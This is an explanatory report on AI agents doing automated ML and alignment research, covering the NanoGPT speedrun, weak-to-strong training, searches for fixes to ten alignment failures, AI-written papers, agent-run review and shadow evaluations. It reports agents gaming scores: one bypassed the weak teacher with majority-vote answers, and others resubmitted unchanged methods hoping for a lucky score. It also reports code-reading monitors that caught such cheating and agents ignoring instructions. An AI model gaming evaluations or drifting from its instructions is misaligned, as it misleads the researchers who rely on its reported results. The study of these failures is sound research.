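Agents score lower than the developers here, but only the agents were limited to ten hours on one GPU. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how a human engineer would do under the same limits.

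### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026). A newer track counts training steps instead of minutes. Its contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights, and related settings such as the learning rate schedule.

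In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reduced the step count to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990.

Much of this record depended on the work of the human contestants the agents beat. The agents could read the contestants' public code, and Claude Code's best version relied on an optimizer change that a contestant had published. Claude Code found that change only because the staff had restarted it and the new session looked up the latest proposals. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff also stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method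 it was stuck on.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the experiment without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, with eight GPUs for each run. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was by then 2,600 steps, although the contest had not yet accepted it. To set a record, an agent had to train its version with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859 rather than 3.28. This margin reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

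| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Days of work | Share of gap to human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, whereas the agents of 2024 gained little from longer budgets and the GPT-5 agent levelled off after nine hours. The figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the best one. But the human record is the work of a whole community over months.

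GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read the contestants' work. It also had far more time and some human help then, so access to that work explains only part of the difference. The August agents may still have known many published methods from their training data. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run.

Most models had similar ideas but differed mainly in how well they experimented. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result on a single seed or after a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retested failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together, which a simple greedy loop would miss.

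In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology found that coding agents recovered only 9.3 percent of human progress. The agents spent most of their computation on hyperparameter tuning and seldom implemented the algorithmic changes they considered. This figure is lower than Prime Intellect's, but the two are not directly comparable because the agents and starting points differed.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

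Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The measure is the performance gap recovered,

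PGR = (s − w)/(c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's score, s is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and c is the score it reaches when it learns from correct answers instead. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents started where the researchers had stopped, and they worked a combined 800 hours, compared with the 112 that two people would have worked in a week of eight-hour days.

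The methods only partly transferred to new tasks. The best one scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where its score was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that this trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

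Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries. Anthropic describes the research problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success.

### Ten alignment failures

An agent that optimises a single score can find a method that works only for that score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reduced this risk by grading each method on three to five benchmarks, none of whose test questions the agents saw. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models and ran a separate search for a way to reduce each:

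1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far and chooses a method. It then describes the method in a "mini-paper" before there are any results, and cannot change the text afterwards.
3. A monitor, also using Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the mini-paper matches the code.
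4. The agent trains the target model, which has 2 to 7 billion weights, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and returns only totals. The held-out data belongs to a user account that the agents cannot read.
6. The score and the code go to a forum and a leaderboard, where all five agents can build on them. The agent then starts a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried.

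The search runs for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising. The forum seems to help. Without it, the result on one failure dropped from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though this was a single run.

The evaluator measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closes on each benchmark, using (s − b)/(1 − b), where b is the model's score before training and s is its score after. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these results, so closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40 percent, and a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. The evaluator also tests general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualifies a method if the model gets clearly worse at any of them.

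| Failure | Gap closed by the winning method | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Violating privacy | 57% | no human ideas |
| Seeking power | 41% | 3.5 |
| Making claims a source does not support | 40% | no human ideas |
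| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no human ideas |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The improvements carried over better than in the weak-to-strong study. For every failure, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models also behaved better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that uses another model to stage conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

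The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained each one with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

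That average includes three failures for which no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. On the other four, the five agents needed 8.6 hours, or 43 agent-hours in total. At the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, using the model cost roughly $170, not counting the GPUs. A full eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. A person whose method narrowly failed the capability check could not fix it, while the agents could try again after every failure. The agents' result is also the best of about 150, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

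On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent, but the first figure averages the best methods from several searches, while the second averages all six human ideas. The agents' lead is much smaller when only the best method from each side is compared. Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that the human proposal closed about 68 percent of the gap. Both methods had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

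Starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the agents either. Thirty searches that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not, though the agents in both groups had read the same literature. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, giving each agent a different vague direction had helped a lot. Chen and colleagues tried five different human ideas at once on disguised harmful requests. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final result was no better.

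The capability check is the weakest part of the evidence. Instruction-following declined under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. The check misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it can rule out a collapse but not a smaller, real loss. Some of the improvement in behaviour may have come with such a loss.

Another monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method.

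Chen and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet's training closed 65 percent of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The agent was optimising for the audit that produced these figures, whereas Anthropic's production training has to serve many other purposes.

### Whether scored tasks are representative

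The usual objection to all these results is that research seldom comes with a score. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and faster feedback. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each test took only half an hour of training. They expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and agents working on those failures could test far fewer ideas. People also chose the failures and checked that the benchmarks measured them, and agents have nothing to optimise on a problem that lacks a benchmark.

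A program can grade much of the work done in AI laboratories, such as lowering validation loss, speeding up GPU code and raising benchmark scores through post-training. Small contests can also produce methods that are useful for training large models. According to 4o4 AI's summary of METR's analysis, Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun, was later used to train the large language models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, the speedrun's official history credited four records to AI agents.

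This reply shows that scored work is valuable, but not that agents can do the most important part of it, which is inventing new methods that still work on much larger models. Muon was such a method, but agents have been weak at inventing them, both on MLS-Bench and in the speedrun. The agents' best weak-to-strong method brought no clear gain on a production model. The alignment methods transferred better, but only to models with up to 14 billion weights, and the experiment on Opus 4.8 was a new search rather than a test of the old methods. METR also considers it an open question how faster progress on the speedrun would combine with the other parts of AI development.

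The evidence is strongest for problems where each trial takes few resources and the score is hard to game. On these problems, current agents can find methods that beat those an experienced researcher proposes in a day without feedback, and the best agents keep improving their results for a week. No study has yet given researchers and current agents the same tools, the same number of trials and several days to use them. Such a study would still leave out the ability to choose problems and to judge results that no program can grade, which shadow evaluations test more directly.

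## Producing a complete research paper without human help

Systems that write whole papers work on open research questions, so most of the evidence about them consists of verdicts from reviewers, some of which are language models.

The best-documented system is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with researchers at Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. Version 1, from 2024, extends code that people have written, while version 2, from 2025, writes its own code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both versions.

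### Version 1: extending a human template

The template is a small working program that trains a model on a standard benchmark, for example a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. From there the system goes through seven steps:

1. Idea. The language model proposes variations on the ideas in a growing archive. Each has a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and the model rates it from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.
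2. Novelty check. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, in up to ten rounds, refining its queries as it goes. The system discards ideas that are too close to published work.
3. Code. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the template to carry out the plan. If the program crashes, Aider reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to four times per experiment.
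4. Experiments. The system runs up to five experiments in sequence, with a limit of two hours each. After each one, the model writes notes in a journal, which it uses to plan the next.
5. Figures. The system plots the results and adds the plots to the journal.
6. Manuscript. Aider fills in a blank conference template section by section. Up to 20 rounds of literature search supply the citations, and the model has to write a reason for including each one. It then revises the text several times and fixes errors that stop the document from compiling.
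7. Review. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, grades the result.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports a cost of $15 per paper. The cost is this low partly because the agent starts from a template. A person has already chosen the dataset and the metric and got a training run working, so the agent only has to find something to change.

### Version 2: a tree search without a template

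Version 2 starts with a proposal that resembles the abstract of a paper, setting out a problem, a new method and the expected result. The model searches the literature while it writes the proposal and revises it in the light of what it finds. It then has to write the first script itself, so the experiments go through four stages:

| Stage | Purpose | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a basic version working | A prototype runs |
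| Hyperparameter tuning | Find good settings | Training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Main experiments | Carry out the research plan | The budget runs out |
| Ablation studies | Remove or change parts to see which ones matter | The budget runs out |

Each stage has its own tree search. To make a new version, or node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script for up to an hour. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. Otherwise it plots the results and shows the plots to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. If GPT-4o finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system also marks the node as buggy.

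The system then picks several nodes to work on in parallel. With a fixed probability, it takes a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses the most promising of the working nodes based on their performance, training curves and figure quality. At the end of a stage, a language model picks one node as the starting point for the next stage.

AIDE also chooses between working scripts, but it compares their scores. An open question has no single score to compare, so version 2 relies on a model's judgement to guide the search. A persuasive figure can therefore influence the search as much as a sound result can.

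Replication nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds, and aggregation nodes combine the results into a mean and a standard deviation. This helps check whether a result was due to luck, which a simple greedy loop doesn't do. OpenAI's o1 then writes the manuscript and revises it several times, while GPT-4o checks that each caption matches its figure. The whole process takes several hours, sometimes more than 15.

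People still have some influence over what the system studies. They name the field, and the prompt lists ten example datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository. People can add other datasets by downloading them and writing instructions for using them.

### How accurate the Automated Reviewer is

The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five independent reviews of a paper. The model then acts as an area chair, weighing the reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

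The developers tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. One set of papers was from 2017 to 2024 and the other was from 2025, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the 2025 decisions. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The human figures measure how well the two committees' decisions agreed.

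| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing scores 0.5. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* claims that the Automated Reviewer matches people, and on this measure it does. But the human committee was strict and rejected half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer makes the opposite mistake and accepts about half of the bad ones.

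If the program were used as a filter, most of the papers it accepted would be ones that the main ICLR conference rejected. The conference accepted 32 percent of submissions in 2025. At that rate, the program would correctly accept 0.32 × 0.83 ≈ 27 percent of all submissions and wrongly accept 0.68 × 0.52 ≈ 35 percent.

The developers also report that the program scores higher than people on F1, the harmonic mean of the share of its accepted papers that deserved acceptance and the share of deserving papers that it accepted. It scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, compared with 0.49 for the human committee. However, about 44 percent of those papers had been accepted, so a reviewer that accepted everything would score 2 × 0.44/(1 + 0.44) ≈ 0.61. The human figure comes from NeurIPS, which accepted a smaller share of papers, and this lowers the score. The developers say that the comparison is inexact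 because the papers came from different conferences.

The developers found that this reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the underlying model was newer and when the tree search had more nodes. Papers from the newest models tested, released in mid-2025, scored close to the borderline for a workshop. Real improvement is plausible, since better models also write better code. But the developers validated the reviewer on papers written by people, who rarely combine fluent text with an experiment that never tested the idea. Scores could therefore also rise if newer models only wrote more convincingly.

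### Three manuscripts at a workshop

To have people judge the system's work, the team submitted three manuscripts written by version 2 to the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects informative negative results in deep learning. The conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board approved the test. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in total. Its reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

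One of the three manuscripts, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and in the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand to do with any AI-generated paper that passed review. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

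The workshop accepted 70 percent of its submissions. If each of the three manuscripts had had that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 percent, and two acceptances would have been the most likely result. There would still have been a 22 percent chance of one acceptance or none, so the test can't show whether the manuscripts were worse than the average submission. Version 2 can, however, write a paper that passes for an ordinary workshop paper. The team's own researchers also reviewed the three manuscripts and agreed that one was good enough for a workshop, but thought none was good enough for the main conference.

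People picked the most promising outputs at every stage but did not edit the ideas, code or text. They chose the final three papers by whether the idea suited the workshop, the formatting was correct, and the code ran and did what the paper claimed. The team argues that without this selection the system would still have produced the same three papers, among others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but the acceptance rate of everything the system wrote would probably have been lower. Checking the code also removed papers whose code failed or did not do what they claimed, which is the fault that a reviewer who reads only the manuscript is least likely to notice.

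### Other accepted papers

Several other systems have had papers accepted. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers accepted in double-blind review before a conference in April 2025. The amount of human input varied by paper.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted its paper on getting language models to drop their safety training over the course of a conversation. The conference accepts roughly a fifth of submissions. Intology says that people made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors. These contributions are modest, but version 2 of The AI Scientist does all three jobs itself, so Zochi's result is stronger evidence of quality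 but weaker evidence of full automation.

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rules by asking for papers written mainly by AI systems and having AI systems review them first. Of 315 submissions, 80 got past the AI reviewers, and the organisers chose 48 of those with the help of human reviewers (Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*). One of the accepted papers came from the four attempts described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The other three failed during implementation or evaluation, before reaching a reviewer, so a count of accepted papers would leave them out.

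### What an acceptance proves

An accepted paper says little about a system's usual quality unless we know how many papers were submitted. Suppose a company submits 20 papers, each with a 10 percent chance of acceptance. The probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent, and at $15 a paper, writing all 20 costs $300. If the company announced only the success, readers couldn't tell it from a company whose papers are usually good. The AI Scientist's test is better because the team submitted to a single venue and reported both rejections.

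Even for a single honest submission, acceptance depends heavily on who reviews it. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* objects to blind peer review as a test of AI research because of this inconsistency, and because the system is overstretched and the reviews are often poor. Its shadow evaluations instead rely on people who have spent months on the same question.

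Reviewers of conference papers also seldom run the code. They can judge whether a paper is clear and its argument plausible, but they largely have to trust that the experiment happened as described. They trust human researchers partly because a researcher has a reputation to lose and may have to answer for mistakes later, which isn't true of an agent.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, independently tested version 1 of The AI Scientist and found serious faults. Coding errors caused 42 percent of its experiments to fail. Its novelty check labeled well-known techniques as new, and its manuscripts had a median of only five citations. Some manuscripts also contained invented numbers or leftover placeholder text. The evaluators were still impressed that the system could produce a full manuscript for $6 to $15, with about three and a half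 hours of human work.

The developers concede much of this in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which lists naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations among their system's common failures. They respond that machine-learning systems tend to improve quickly once they work at all and that agents can complete longer and longer tasks, though they allow that overconfident errors might persist and keep the output untrustworthy. The faults in version 1 are thus poor evidence about a system built on current models, but a newer system's papers need the same close examination, even if a workshop has accepted them.

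### Papers by the hundred

Cost no longer limits how many papers these systems can produce. Each of the roughly 100 FARS papers cost about $1,000, around 70 times as much as a paper from version 1 of The AI Scientist, but still little compared with a researcher's salary. Reading the papers costs more than writing them, which is why the AI Scientist paper warns that such systems could overwhelm peer review.

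The largest experiment so far also tried to have agents do the checking. It ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, where 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the project, and their preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared on 19 November. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the project in detail.

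People in each laboratory provided the hardware, set the budget and chose broad topics. They were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers, but Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the only evidence of how closely they followed this rule is the laboratories' own reports. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or probed openly available language models with at most 14 billion weights, so other agents could rerun them. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they created.

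A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, around 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This protects well against numbers that an agent has miscopied or made up, but it can't show that the experiment measured the right thing. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and mistook them for a "collapse" of self-improvement. An agent could use the ledger to trace such a plot back to its files and still miss the mistake.

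The agents were fairly willing to admit errors. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before their studies came out. One headed its message "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE", according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. Only 22.6 percent of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often.

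But they often misinterpreted those negative results. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If a method improves accuracy by one point but scores vary by three points between seeds, a handful of runs will often show no significant improvement.

### A journal run by agents

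In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as its editor. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

Most of the journal's referees read only the text. The journal tested them on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions of the same drafts. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected ones, because the corrections openly mentioned the limitation. The editor could therefore hardly tell from an objection whether the flaw was still there.

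Testing the criticisms with code was more informative. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones, so the referees were also poor at telling which problems mattered. One agent withdrew its paper after it found benchmark answers in the material its system could read. Without those answers, accuracy dropped from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

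### AI judges and human preprints

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints on similar subjects from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models graded the full texts out of 10 without knowing who had written them. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives these averages:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
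|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

There are reasons to doubt the agents' high marks in the first two rows. The journal's own reviews found overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions, and most abstracts with null results stated the wrong conclusion from them. The Gemini judges saw only text, like the referees who could not tell a corrected draft from a flawed one. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judging set-ups the team tried failed a simple test with scrambled words. Such judges may be rewarding careful wording and thorough documentation, which language models produce easily.

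The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Maier reports that papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. That procedure seems to have mattered more than whether agents or humans wrote the papers.

When the team examined what the papers contributed, it found a much wider gap in novelty than the small one in the table. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from major conferences, all on continual learning, which means training a model on new material without losing what it has already learned. About 90 percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76 percent of the human papers and 11 percent of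 the agents' studies. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test set-up they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

This second comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and the agents' studies were not selected that way. Unselected human preprints would presumably fall below 90 percent. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the agents also tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing benchmarks. According to Times Higher Education, the team expects stronger models to remove many of the coding errors, but thinks original questions and lasting conclusions will still depend on people.

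## Giving an agent an open research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by a Princeton-led group including Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor, reports two shadow evaluations in which the original papers' authors served as reviewers.

### The two questions and the set-up

Both questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agents could not find the answers on the web or recall them from training. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets they thought would be enough to answer them.

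The first paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about a language model's "persona", meaning its stable habits of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether a persona consists of separate traits that someone could measure and control by changing the model's weights.

The second paper, from a group that included University of Toronto researchers, is about TabPFN, a model that predicts labels for new rows of a table from labeled rows in its input, without further training. If the new rows come from a different population, TabPFN's accuracy can drop without anyone noticing, because the correct labels often arrive late or never. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy has dropped but ignores harmless changes in the data. The agent also had to show that the detector depends on how TabPFN works and would do worse, or not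 work at all, on an ordinary model.

Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a Linux machine, web access, credits for renting GPUs, and $3,000 to spend on the language model. It could check its remaining time and money and delegate work to subagents, which are separate sessions of the model with their own tasks. One subagent served as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. Each agent also had instructions to consult three outside AI review tools, including refine.ink, for which it had one paid credit worth $60.

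In trial runs, the agents had stopped exploring too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The original deadline was five days. Both agents submitted drafts that their own referee had rated "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also patched a fault in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite.

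### What the original authors thought

David Africa reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen reviewed the TabPFN paper. Each reviewer was an author of the original work. The first four scores are out of 4, the overall score is out of 6, and confidence is out of 5.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Significance | 2 | 2 |
| Originality | 3 | 2 |
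| Overall | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The fault in OpenClaw was the only technical obstacle they could not overcome. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

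The TabPFN paper made two negative claims. The first was that a detector without labels can't notice a change in how the labels depend on the data if the data look the same. This is true but close to trivial, since such a detector would see no difference. The second was that TabPFN's internal signals give a detector no advantage on other changes either. The agent had tried several such signals without success. Nguyen agreed that those particular signals don't work, but called it "a huge leap" to go from them to a general claim.

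The paper also proposed a detector that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data, and Nguyen considered this the only respectable result. But its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen also found the detector almost identical to earlier work.

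One finding in the Personas paper interested Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. When the agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, the bad behaviour did not appear. But Africa suspected that the agent had failed to produce bad behaviour largely because its datasets were small and home-made, so the finding could be an artefact.

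### The TabPFN run

The hours below count from the start of the run.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By hour 14 | The agent has considered six approaches and dropped them all. It commits to a paper with a negative result. |
| Later | Four rented GPU machines keep crashing because a system directory is missing. The agent finds the cause and fixes it. |
| Later | The first draft goes to the AI reviewers. Ten rounds of review and revision follow, each ending in "Weak Reject". |
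| Later | A repeat of the experiment on a second model seems to reverse the main finding. The agent checks the statistics and discovers an error. |
| Hour 116.5 | The agent stops work, 3.5 hours before the deadline. |
| Hour 119 | The team adds 24 hours. |
| Hour 142 | The agent submits its final draft, again rated "Weak Reject", with 59 percent of the model budget unspent. |

After hour 14, the agent spent its remaining 100-plus hours checking and rewriting a conclusion it had already reached. Much of that work was competent. For example, the agent could easily have reported the false reversal as a discovery, but it looked for a mistake first. The damage was done in the first 14 hours, when the agent gave up six ideas for good after only small experiments.

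### Five failure modes in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five failure modes. One was poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The agents tested reasonable ideas on data that were too limited or too artificial to settle anything. In the TabPFN run, the agent mostly used real datasets with changes it had introduced itself, and used naturally changed data only in its last set of experiments. The Personas agent chose five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and its results did not hold when it tested ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a high score could simply mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary.

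The agents also failed to respond creatively to good criticism. The referee subagent objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is also Nguyen's main point. The agent narrowed its claims and added caveats, where a researcher might have designed a stronger test or asked the question differently. Africa saw the same in the Personas run, where the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

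This was difficult partly because the reviews listed fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts when the other tools were far more critical. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also warns that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

The third weakness was a failure to backtrack. Both agents reran experiments and corrected details, but neither abandoned its general approach after the first day. They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, although they used subagents constantly for other work. The Personas agent came closest to starting over in its extra day, when it spent nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method, which failed.

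The agents judged their time and budget poorly. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its referee had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human writing how long work takes people, and that they don't recognise that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench, a scored task, and someone had to tell it to continue each time.

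The last failure mode is instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early and later ignores it. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After five hours the first method had given some basic positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. Only one of the agents used its refine.ink credit. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although NeurIPS allows nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The team blames context compaction for much of the drift.

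These categories overlap, since an agent that accepts weak evidence too early will also appear uncreative and unable to backtrack. The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning, and others "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agent could not abandon its first conclusion.

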